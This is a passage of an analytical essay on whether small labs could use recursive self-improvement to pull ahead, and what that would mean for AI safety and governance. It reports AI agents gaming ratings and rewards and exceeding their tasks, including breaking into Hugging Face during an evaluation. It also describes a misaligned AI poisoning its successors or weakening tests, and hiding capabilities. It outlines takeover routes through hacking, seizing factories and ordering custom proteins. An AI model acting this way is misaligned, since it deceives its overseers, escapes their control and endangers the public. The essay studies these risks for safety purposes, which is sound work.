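The founders reply that ideas matter more than chips. The best evidence for this comes from Magic, which says it may be the smallest team in the world training models with a trillion parameters. Magic does not have 100,000 chips, so it looked for ways to train more efficiently. It measured how well models predict text and code outside their training data, and found that its recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. It then used ten times as much computation to train another model, for about $4 million, which outperformed all the open models it tested. Magic estimates that a model this good would have cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe.

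Magic has made its recipe about 500 times more efficient since late 2024 by combining tens of changes to the architecture, training method and data, rather than through one brilliant idea. For each candidate change, it trained three models spanning a hundredfold range of computation and kept the change only if the trend suggested that it would help at scale. Ricursive also trained a competitive model for $32 million. It scored 80.5 on a benchmark of agentic coding, slightly above the 80.1 of Reflection's model, which has almost eight times as many parameters and, by Ricursive's estimate, cost ten times as much.

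If a small project had a recipe ten times as efficient as everyone else's, its $410 million would go as far as $4.1 billion. That would put it within a factor of three of a company that spends $10 billion on a run.

Magic could compare its recipe only with those behind open models, because the leading companies do not release their base models. Its lead over open developers is also shrinking. Magic used about 31 times less computation than Kimi K2 to predict private code equally well, but it reports signs that the newer Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which would cut the advantage to about 12 times. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have many more researchers looking for the same improvements and may have found most of them already. To match a $10 billion run with $410 million, a project would need to be 24 times as efficient as the company spending the $10 billion, and Magic's measurements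 do not show how its efficiency compares with that of the leading companies.

One of Magic's own tests suggests that its best model is still far behind OpenAI's. After a short period of reinforcement learning, the model solved 72% of 400 unpublished competition math problems, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65% and Kimi K3 solved 75%. The comparison is harsh because the other models presumably had far more reinforcement learning, but Magic would have to pay for that extra training too.

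The small labs' experience also supports the view that some ideas have to be tested at scale. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for large ones. Ricursive Intelligence rejected one change because it worked in smaller models but not at 4 billion parameters. Another change made no difference in small models and began to help only at 4 billion. Neither company has tested its recipe at close to the scale of a $1 billion training run.

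The founders' budgets suggest that they take this point seriously. Mirendil trained a competitive coding model for under $10 million, then raised another $1 billion and signed a multi-year deal with Google Cloud for chips. Socher, who told reporters that his company is "less about headcount and more about agent count", has committed about $16 million in computing for each of its roughly 25 employees. "You still need compute, you still need to feed it", he said in December, according to Lichtenberg.

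## Whether one project would pull ahead of the rest

The fourth step of the claim requires a lead that rivals cannot close. A seed project that reached superintelligence a week before three larger companies might not stay ahead for long. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long series of blog posts from late 2008 in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether one project could gain such a lead. Yudkowsky expected an AI to go from modest ability to far beyond anything else in the world within weeks or even hours. Most people who disagreed thought this rise too fast, but Hanson mainly objected that it would not happen in one place.

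### The toolmaker and the chain reaction

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, with a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improved tools for its own developers, who use them to make still better ones, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968, his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood what computers could do long before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team building such tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see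 modern computers would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson later made the same point about cities. The land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people want to be near the other people there. Nobody expects a genius to discover a deep theory of cities, build a perfect one on empty land and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work because people have got many details right, and Hanson thought minds were similar.

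Hanson also wrote that the winner's margin grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when winning once makes it easier to win again, and shrinks when information leaks or when competitors share standards or need supplies from one another. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every alternative, while farming and industry left much smaller gaps between competitors. Hanson attributed this trend mainly to information leaking more easily, and expected it to continue.

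Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a useful precedent because better tools did not improve the team's brains. Human researchers already produce roughly exponential progress with unchanging brains, so he expected that once an AI was redesigning its own thinking, progress would either stall or accelerate explosively. Smooth progress between those extremes would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

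He compared this to a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more, but doubles about every 1,160 generations if each leads to 1.0006 more. An AI project could cross a similar threshold through a new insight or through more hardware. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to carry out its planned improvements, but then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or rents a bigger cluster. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five.

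This explains why takeoff might be sudden, but not why it would be local. Yudkowsky argued that it would be local because it is hard for AIs to share what they learn. In 2008, every research group had its own design, so an improvement to one program's code was useless to the others. Even two AIs with identical code would form their own concepts after seeing their first apple, and neither could read the other's. Improvements would therefore stay with the project that made them. He added that even if AIs learned to trade improvements, people could not install them in their own brains.

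### What later evidence favours

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay from 2023, compares their predictions with what has happened since and gives Hanson a slightly better record. The table covers five of their disagreements, including one about Cyc, Lenat's attempt after Eurisko to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. The verdicts reflect more recent evidence.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who looks right |
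|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Slightly less likely than not | Yudkowsky |
| Would improvements spread between projects? | Hardly at all | Yes, as designs converged | Hanson |
| Would AI need vast computing power? | No, a 2008 desktop might do | Yes | Hanson, so far |
| How many insights were missing? | About ten, perhaps one or two | A great many, mostly small | Unclear |

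The third question matters most for a small project's lead. Hanson argued that new technologies start in a wide variety of styles and then converge, as cars did after the early steam-powered models. AI has converged too. Almost all the leading language models are now transformers, so a better training method for one often helps the others.

Some commenters on the essay agreed with Yudkowsky on this point. Developers still train most large models from scratch and have no general way to copy one model's knowledge directly into another. Averaging the parameters of two models can work, but only if they shared their early training. So Yudkowsky was partly right about the apple. But a rival can copy a training recipe, or train on the leader's outputs, without being able to read the leader's concepts. The short gap between open-weight and closed models is good evidence that improvements spread.

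Yudkowsky underestimated the role of industry. According to one commenter, algorithms became about 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. Another says Hanson correctly expected huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world, and Yudkowsky correctly expected very general AI designs. A desktop computer might still be enough for an undiscovered design like the one *Foom & Doom 1* predicts, but there has been little progress towards general AI without big computers.

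It is harder to judge whether progress comes from many insights or a few. Magic's 500-fold gain in efficiency came from tens of separate changes, as Hanson would have expected. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the progress they measured to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. One of the field's most valuable ideas therefore did not give its inventors a lasting lead, though a secretive project would not have published it.

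Yudkowsky also described what would count against his prediction. He thought it unlikely that programmers with only partial insight would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it did little to improve itself. Language models developed in roughly this way. He ruled out the same AI then passing the level of a very smart human and becoming somewhat superhuman without an intelligence explosion. Current models have not clearly reached that point, since they are superhuman at some kinds of mathematics but still poor at research judgement. His prediction could still come true, but the evidence so far is not encouraging.

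### Whether a weaker version always comes first

Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, gave a simpler argument for gradual change in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. It does not depend on Hanson's views about brains or cities. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the reasoning:

1. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone can build one that is slightly worse.
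2. The slightly worse AI is still very useful, so people will already be using it widely.
3. The extremely powerful AI will therefore arrive in a world that earlier versions have already changed a great deal.

Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing 2.8% a year, and doubling in four years would require 19% a year. This "slow" takeoff would be very fast by economic standards, but it would give governments and rivals some warning.

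He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. If so, by the time a seed project had a useful self-improving system, its rivals would already be running slightly worse ones on more chips.

Yudkowsky replied that a smooth trend in the technology can still produce a sudden change in its effects. Earlier aircraft that could not fly were not 80% as useful as the Wright brothers' plane. If an AI's effective IQ tripled every year, the rise from 5 to 15 would lead to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 would change the world completely.

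Yudkowsky's favourite example was human evolution. Chimpanzee brains are built much like ours, but humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees did not get even part of the way. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. The essay compares this to a company with excellent products but no sales department, whose revenue shoots up when it finally hires salespeople. AI companies deliberately try to make their systems useful, so they should leave fewer easy gains of this kind. Yudkowsky granted that this makes a difference, but said the human case still shows that a modest change in design can open up a huge range of abilities at once.

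AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts found no argument that raises the chance of a large jump in AI much above the very low rate for all technologies, though it considers the question open. The companies' experience since then also fits Christiano's argument, because their agents have become mediocre at AI research without starting an explosion. His prediction about world output remains untested, and it could fail even if he is right about the technology, for example if regulators take years to approve products or an AI hides what it can do.

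Even if there is a hidden threshold, it would help a small project only if crossing it takes an idea that the large companies have missed. If crossing it takes a bigger model, the companies with the biggest clusters will probably get there first.

### How speed stretches a lead

Suppose that a leader automates its research and begins to progress ten times as fast as before. A rival reaches the same point three months later. By then, the leader has made 10 × 3 = 30 months of progress at the old rate. If the rival also speeds up tenfold, it stays three months behind on the calendar but 30 months behind in capability. In general,

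gap in capability = pace × delay

This is why Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The size of the effect depends on how much progress speeds up. At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, a three-month lead equals less than six months of progress at the old rate.

The gap can also shrink again. If a shortage of chips makes the tenfold pace temporary, the rival gets the same burst three months later. Once both return to the old pace, the leader is only three months ahead again, so it would have to use its advantage while the burst lasted.

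*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses similar arithmetic to argue that one project could dominate even if many projects improve gradually. A three-year lead at ten times the normal pace of technology, or a 0.3-year lead at a hundred times, equals 30 years of ordinary progress. Nations with leads of that size have been able to dominate others. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, cites the Gulf War to show how decisive a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology can be.

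By that standard, 30 months is not nearly enough. To get 20 to 30 years ahead, a project with a three-month lead would have to speed up technology 80- to 120-fold, including weapons and manufacturing as well as AI research.

### Copying, theft and bigger clusters

The calculation so far assumes that the rival finds everything out for itself and has the same resources as the leader. The table shows what happens when these assumptions don't hold. In every case, the leader runs at ten times the old pace and the rival starts three months behind.

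| What the rival does | Largest gap, in months at the old pace | Time to catch up after the rival's change |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the method itself after three months and runs at the same pace | 30 | Never |
| Learns the method after one month and runs at the same pace | 12 | Never |
| Steals the leader's newest model after one month | 12 | Immediate |
| Finds the method itself and runs at 20 times the old pace | 30 | 3 months |
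| Finds the method itself and runs at 100 times the old pace | 30 | 10 days |

The last row follows from the research equation if λ is 0.5 and the rival has a hundred times as many chips. If the rival hires someone from the leader who knows the method, the gap stops growing but doesn't close. If the rival steals the trained model, the gap closes at once, and the side with more chips then pulls ahead.

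Rivals might also copy each advance after a delay. If progress were ten times as fast, a one-month delay would leave them ten months behind, measured at the old pace. If AI made copying ten times as fast too, the delay would fall to three days and the gap would return to one month. Kokotajlo accepts that his argument fails if leaks speed up as much as the technology does. Leaks might not speed up that much, since recruiting a spy or luring away an employee still takes time. But training on a competitor's outputs is largely automatic, and rivals could use AI to search for the same idea.

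A small project would probably start behind the largest companies. Suppose it is 15 months behind when it finds a way to work ten times as fast, while the leading company continues at the old pace. The project gains nine months on the company every month, so it draws level after about seven weeks and is a year ahead after three months. If the company then learns the method and uses it to work at 20 times the old pace, it catches up in about five weeks. The project would have been in front for less than three months.

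Being small helps with secrecy in some ways. The project can use everything that others publish and publish nothing itself, and 25 people are easier to screen than several thousand. But in a team of 25, most people will know the important ideas, so a single departure could give them away. The need for money also makes secrecy harder. Recursive and Mirendil both published demonstrations in their first year, from which competitors can infer that there is something worth looking for. Selling access to a model brings in revenue without revealing how it works, but customers can then train their own models on its outputs.

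If the project sells nothing, it depends on investors. A rich backer can sustain it for a while, as Google did with DeepMind, which ran at a loss for years. This becomes harder if AI makes the whole economy grow quickly, because competitors that sell their products can spend the revenue on more chips.

### What a decisive advantage requires

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". A project with such a lead could use it to create a "singleton", a single authority with no serious rival. In *Superintelligence*, he argues that reaching superintelligence a few months before anyone else might be enough, and that the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a fast takeoff. He also expects the successful project to be well funded.

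Intelligence would help, but the leader would also need to turn it into power over the physical world. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world, partly because it chose not to try. But it also lacked the factories to build enough bombs for its four-year lead to be decisive. It had only a few in the first year, and it's far from clear that using them would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had just survived the loss of much of its territory and army.

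A superintelligent AI would face similar practical problems:

- **Chips.** It needs them to run copies of itself and to train a successor. A small project rents them, often from a competitor, as Mirendil does from Google. This is the kind of dependence that Hanson expected to limit a winner's margin, since the owner of the chips can raise the price or end the contract.
- **Factories.** Designs for better robots or weapons are of little use until somebody builds them, and building a factory takes much longer than designing one on a computer.
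- **Experiments.** Many facts about biology and materials are not in any book. A cell grows at the same speed however intelligent the observer is.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI could avoid most of these delays by inventing molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. It could order custom proteins from laboratories over the internet and receive them in 72 hours. Thinking a million times faster would not shorten the delivery time, so if each design depended on the result of the last, a three-month lead would allow only about 30 rounds of experiments. The AI could test many designs in each round, and good simulations might make most of the tests unnecessary, but no one knows whether 30 rounds would be enough.

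The AI could also try to get control of existing factories and computers through trade, persuasion or hacking. This might be much faster than building new ones, but it would be harder to hide, and rivals or governments could respond before the project was strong enough to resist them. A project might therefore be far ahead in AI research for several months without ever gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

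### Who gains most from a discovery that both can use

Recursive has less than 3% of OpenAI's yearly budget for research computing. If it found a way to make that computing 100 times as productive, it would have the equivalent of about 2.7 times OpenAI's budget. Once OpenAI learned the method, Recursive would fall back to less than 3% of OpenAI's level. Both companies would be much better off than before, but Recursive would have gained nothing on OpenAI unless it had used its time ahead to get more chips or make another discovery.

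If the method works best at large scale, sharing it leaves the small project further behind the company, even if the project discovered it. For example, suppose capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the algorithm's level and T is computing power. If the project has 3 units of computing power and the company has 100, an algorithm at level 3 gives them capabilities of 9 and 300. Raising the algorithm to level 100 leaves the project at 9 and takes the company to 10,000.

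A small project would have its best chance of pulling ahead of a much larger one with a method that needs few chips and gains little from having more. A cluster a hundred times as large would then add almost nothing, and the small project's head start would matter much more. But thousands of other groups could also afford such a method, so once it leaked, the project would have far more rivals than before.

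## What a fast or cheap takeoff would do to safety work

A project that got ahead, even for a few months, would have to control the AI it had built. A fast takeoff would leave less time to find and fix failures, self-modification might change the AI's goals, and a cheap route would leave the work to small teams with few safety staff. These problems can occur separately. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a brain-like AI that could take off quickly and cheaply without modifying itself, while a large company could automate its research at enormous expense.

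### Less time to find failures

The feedback loop alone does not make safety harder. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun points out that developers have for years used each generation of models to help write code for the next. During that time they could release a model, see how it failed and correct the problem in later training.

These corrections take calendar time. Suppose developers need three months to notice a new kind of failure, understand it and train it away. At the normal pace, the model that gets the correction is three months more advanced than the one that failed. If progress is ten times as fast, that model is 30 months more advanced, and the correction may no longer work.

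Bigger jumps between models also remove warnings. If AIs got slightly better at deceiving people with each version, developers would probably catch several clumsy attempts before they faced a competent one. They would see no such attempts if a single training run took an AI from being too weak to try deception to being able to deceive them undetected. Similarly, Ord argues that society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. He also expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them.

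Some kinds of testing would speed up too. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks, developers need about 30,000 trials, and they can run many of these at once. Chan and colleagues think defences could keep up with threats in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. They worry more about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

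Human attention does not speed up at all. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, human code review became a bottleneck as AI wrote more of the company's code. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change as well. This helps, but in a retrospective test it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Chan and colleagues say that people who do less of the research may also lose the expertise they need to spot problems.

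A project could deliberately slow down to do more testing. Byrnes thinks this would require excellent secrecy and a large lead, and would gain months at best. A small project less than three months ahead would lose its lead if it spent longer than that on extra tests.

### Whether an AI would keep its goals

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that a seed AI with sound goals would preserve them. It would judge any change to its own code by predicting how well the result would serve its current goals. Suppose an AI wants to cure diseases and considers a rewrite that would make it care only about chess. It predicts that the rewritten AI would cure fewer people, so it rejects the change.

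Yudkowsky thought that rules imposed from outside would not last, because a self-modifying AI could remove any rule it saw no reason for. He compared a good design feature to a fast sorting algorithm, which the AI would restore if someone replaced it with a slower one. In the same way, an AI that wanted to be Friendly would repair mistakes in its own safeguards. He wrote that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost", so this approach only works if the AI's basic motivation is right.

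His safeguard against a fast takeoff has the same weakness. The Alignment Forum's page on *Creating Friendly AI* describes a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers ask the AI to wait while they catch up, but an AI with the wrong goals would have little reason to agree.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the argument holds. The ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current goals. An agent that used its future goals instead could give itself goals that were easy to satisfy. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also concludes that an agent would choose to keep its goals. It notes that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could rewrite its goals only after proving that its present goals favoured the change.

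An AI would protect bad goals by the same reasoning. If its developers had accidentally taught it to make patients' records look healthy, it would reject a rewrite that made it care about the patients, because the records would then look worse. Yudkowsky saw this problem and listed preserving current goals among the tendencies to avoid. He wanted the AI to treat whatever the programmers wrote as evidence about what its goals should be, so that it would welcome corrections.

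The proof also assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated what could go wrong with less perfect agents. In their model, an agent can gain at most 1 unit of value at each step, and it gives each step γ times as much weight as the one before. The most it can achieve is therefore 1/(1 − γ). If ε is the size of its flaw, the worst possible losses are:

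- **Slightly wrong goals:** 2ε/(1 − γ), however long the agent runs.
- **Slightly imperfect choices:** ε/γ^(t−1) after t steps, until nothing is left to lose.

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the agent can achieve at most 10 units. An agent with slightly wrong goals loses at most 0.2 of them. An agent that chooses imperfectly could lose 0.01 units at first, about 0.1 after 23 steps, 1 after 45 and all 10 after 67. This happens because the agent gives little weight to the future. It counts a loss 44 steps ahead as only about 1% of the same loss now, so if it overlooks tiny losses, it can accept a rewrite that causes a very large loss later.

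These are worst cases rather than forecasts, because Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change anything about itself and that nobody can correct it. But their result about wrong goals is less reassuring than it sounds, because it assumes that the agent's goals are close to the right ones in every situation. A real AI's goals could look right in every test and still be badly wrong in an untested situation.

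### Successors that nobody writes

Yudkowsky's seed AI could read its own goals and copy them into the next version, but a trained model can't do this. It can choose its successor's training data, write the tests and change the training method, but the successor's goals still come out of training. An AI that wanted to preserve its goals would therefore face much the same alignment problem as its human developers. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls it an open question whether authorised goals would persist while language models repeatedly revise the process that improves them.

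Early experiments suggest that self-improvement can make a system less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compares the safety of several systems before and after they improved themselves. In one of them, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. The researchers ran this training for 200 steps, tested the model's responses to harmful requests every ten steps, and found that its safety gradually declined. They found such a decline even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

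A system can also become less safe when the model's parameters stay the same. A coding agent that saved lessons from its earlier work refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it had any lessons and 54.4% afterwards. Another system improved its coding by making three attempts and selecting one, but its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step sometimes picked a more detailed answer that was also more dangerous.

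The experiments show how easily self-improvement can damage a property that the score does not measure. However, a model that stops refusing harmful requests has not necessarily acquired harmful goals of its own.

Models may also pass on traits in ways that are hard to detect. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes starts to prefer cats too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up related traits. If harmful traits spread like this, developers could not remove them just by filtering out harmful text.

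*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general subliminal learning is. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If the effect depends on LoRA, a small project that uses LoRA to save money may face a problem that full training runs may avoid.

A misaligned AI could also deliberately influence its successors. Ord warns that one misaligned system could corrupt all later AIs, and Chan and colleagues describe this as "poisoning" their development. An AI that did most of the research could choose bad training data, weaken a test or falsely report that a safety method had failed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute looks for this behaviour by having models act as research assistants inside an AI company. It also gives them ordinary research tasks to see whether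 they behave differently when the work concerns safety.

Agents can already go well beyond their assigned task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Small errors over many generations

Even a reliable method of passing on goals might fail if a project had to use it many times. If each round keeps the AI aligned with probability p, and the rounds are independent, the chance that it is still aligned after n rounds is pⁿ.

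| Chance of success per round | After 7 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 93% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 70% | 8% | almost 0 |

Clark (2026) uses the figures for 99.9% in *Automating AI Research* to warn that alignment methods need to be almost perfect. The number of rounds matters just as much. An AI needs 49 rounds to pass a hundred times its starting level if it gains 10% per round, but seven if it doubles its ability each time. Fewer rounds mean fewer chances for something to go wrong, though bigger changes are probably harder to get right.

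The calculation underestimates the chance of success if people correct errors along the way. If they caught and reversed nine out of ten errors before the next round, a method that works 99% of the time would become 99.9% reliable, and the chance of success after 50 rounds would rise from 61% to 95%.

Assuming a constant chance of error in each round is too optimistic if one error makes others more likely. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes a simulated customer-service agent that behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. It learned that refunds lead to high ratings, and its safety collapsed at round 60. If the chance of an error starts at 0.1% and grows by a tenth each round, the chance of completing 50 rounds without an error is only 30%, compared with 95% if the risk stays constant. A misaligned AI that was deliberately shaping its successors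 could make the risk grow much faster.

The rounds are also not independent if the same blind spot affects all of them. According to the survey on trustworthy self-improvement, when one model sets tasks and another solves them, the two can increasingly agree on wrong answers. If such a pair checked every new version, 50 successful tests might be hardly better evidence than one.

*SAHOO* (2026) recommends comparing each version with the first model instead of the previous one, to reveal gradual changes. If 1% of an AI's remaining original answers changed in each round, every comparison with the previous version would show little change, but after 50 rounds a comparison with the first model would show that about 40% of the answers had changed.

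### Small teams and no public warning

If a tenth of Recursive's roughly 25 employees worked on safety, that would be two or three people, about as many as METR used to assess Anthropic. They would have to design the tests, monitor the agents and sometimes tell colleagues to stop an experiment on which the company's future depended. One advantage of a small team is that a single cautious founder can stop everything, though an incautious one can just as easily overrule the safety staff.

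A cheap method would also let many more teams try. If each team had an independent 1% chance of making a catastrophic mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 5% with five teams and 63% with a hundred. With the tens of thousands of groups that Byrnes expects for brain-like AI, it would be almost certain.

He also expects nobody to release such an AI before it becomes superintelligent. If it needs very little computing power, its developers won't need revenue from customers to pay for chips, and their engineers can improve the system instead of preparing it for sale. They may also want to study it first, for safety or ethical reasons. It could therefore reach superintelligence while they are still testing it, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. The public would have no earlier failures to learn from, and outside researchers might not know the system existed.

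This is much less likely with the start-ups of 2026. As long as they need a great deal of money for chips, they have good reason to show people what they have built. Only a very cheap method would remove that pressure.

### Whether AI can do the safety research

The most promising reply is that AI can speed up safety research too. In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic had Claude-powered agents look for ways to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how far they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance (the worst expected result) and that of the strong model trained on correct answers (the best). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

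The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. As in other research, AI does best when a machine can score the work, but some of the hardest safety problems involve finding out whether a score can be trusted.

Safety research needs to speed up about as much as capabilities research. If AI made capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast, developers would do ten years of capabilities research and five years of safety research in one year. They would then have half as much safety research for each step in capability as they would at the original speeds.

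Byrnes is more pessimistic. An AI that does not care about alignment might just try to impress the people checking its work, and people have often found incorrect alignment ideas impressive. He also thinks that any brain-like AI able to help with alignment would find it much easier to invent superintelligence, which by then would take only a few more improvements.

His argument is weaker for language models. He welcomes their help, and they are already better researchers than he predicted. They could work on the safety of brain-like AI before anybody builds it, when mistakes would be less dangerous and people would have more time to check the results.

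### Whether a cheap system is easier to study

An AI that is cheap to train would also be cheap to experiment on. If one training run cost $630,000, as in the earlier estimate for a human lifetime of learning, a well-funded safety group could train dozens of versions and see how each change affected the AI's goals. No outside group can do this with the largest language models.

Outsiders can study the method only if they know about it. If the developers publish it, other groups can use it to race towards superintelligence, and Byrnes thinks there would then be no time for the safety research. If they keep it secret, the few people on the project have to do all of that research themselves. Sharing it with a few trusted researchers seems better than either extreme, but developers with a short lead might not want to wait for the results.

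Test results could also go out of date quickly. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to keep learning after its initial training, so it might fail a test of some dangerous skill and then learn that skill a week later.

### Socher's reasons for optimism

According to Lichtenberg, Recursive's chief executive, Socher, said in December 2026 that he did not expect a catastrophe, partly because AI depends on the physical world. He argued that even a factory in which robots build robots needs supplies. He also thinks Recursive has enough control over its AI because people set the rewards.

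The point about supplies is a good argument against robots suddenly taking over the world. It applies much less to software that can do harm with the chips it already has, and Socher himself called AI's growing skill at hacking "a major issue". Choosing the reward also doesn't guarantee the result, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating showed.

Socher's second reason is that companies will turn off an AI that doesn't do what they want, because misaligned products lose money. He described an AI told to raise customer-satisfaction scores, whose quickest solution was to create a million bots that gave the company top ratings. When told to use real customers, it offered them $1,000 gift certificates. A business would notice this and stop it. But the market can't correct a failure nobody notices, or one in an AI that has no customers yet. As Lichtenberg points out, the argument also depends on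 people still being able to turn the AI off.

The third reason is that a pause in AI development would mainly help whoever is ahead. That may be an argument against a pause, but it is no reason to expect self-improving AI to be safe.

Socher also hopes that Flint will calm people's fears because anyone can examine it. People can learn something from it about how Recursive's methods affect a model, but Flint is a small coding model and therefore poor evidence about a superintelligence.

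### Preparing before the method looks relevant

Byrnes concludes that researchers have to work out how to align the new kind of AI, and plan how to test it safely, while it still looks irrelevant. If it goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in less than two years, starting this work when it first does something remarkable would be too late. He works on alignment himself by studying the brain, which researchers can do now even though nobody has built the AI.

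Nobody knows what the AI will look like, so researchers could spend years preparing for a brain-like design and then face something else. But some of the work would be useful for many designs. Developers of language models, for example, also need secure places to test an AI and ways to detect whether it is hiding what it can do.

Preparation also matters more for a small project. A company with thousands of employees can reassign people and chips to safety work when it sees a problem. A team of 25 with a few months' lead would have to rely mostly on methods that others had already developed.

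## How to govern something that may become cheap

A government can make a small team prepare only if it knows the team exists. Most AI rules rely on high costs to make developers easy to find. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Few companies can afford a cluster of 100,000, and it draws over 100 megawatts, so it is hard to hide. Regulators can track the chips because ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of those chips. They can also set a threshold in computing operations and write rules for the few companies above it.

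A cheap route would remove both options. *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that a project could train a brain-like AI on about ten H100s, which Byrnes calls "all-but-impossible to track or govern". Ten H100s use about 7 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric-car charger. Byrnes thinks that knowing where all the giant data centres were and what code they were running would then help governments only marginally.

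### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose each organisation able to build a superintelligence has a 0.1% chance each year of making a reckless attempt. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of n organisations makes such an attempt in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

| Organisations | Chance of an attempt in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
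| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost certain |
| 10,000 | almost certain | almost certain |

With ten thousand organisations, we should expect about ten attempts a year. To bring the yearly risk back down to 0.5%, rules would have to make each organisation 2,000 times less likely to try. A rule that completely stopped 99% of them would be excellent enforcement for almost any other law, but here it would still leave a hundred organisations and a better than even chance of an attempt within seven years.

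Real organisations read the same papers, so their decisions are not independent. One frightening accident could make all of them more careful, and one success could tempt many of them at once. A reckless attempt could also simply fail. Even so, hiring more inspectors would not be enough to extend a system designed for five companies to ten thousand.

### What current laws would require of a seed project

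The three laws that matter most here are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The table draws on the Californian text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It also draws on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, and on the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The costs assume $3 per chip-hour and chips running at 40% of full speed.

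| | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Cost of a run that size | about $208 million | about $21 million |
| Extra condition for the fullest duties | over $500 million in yearly revenue | none |
| Can regulators include a model below the threshold? | No | Yes, if it matches the most advanced models |

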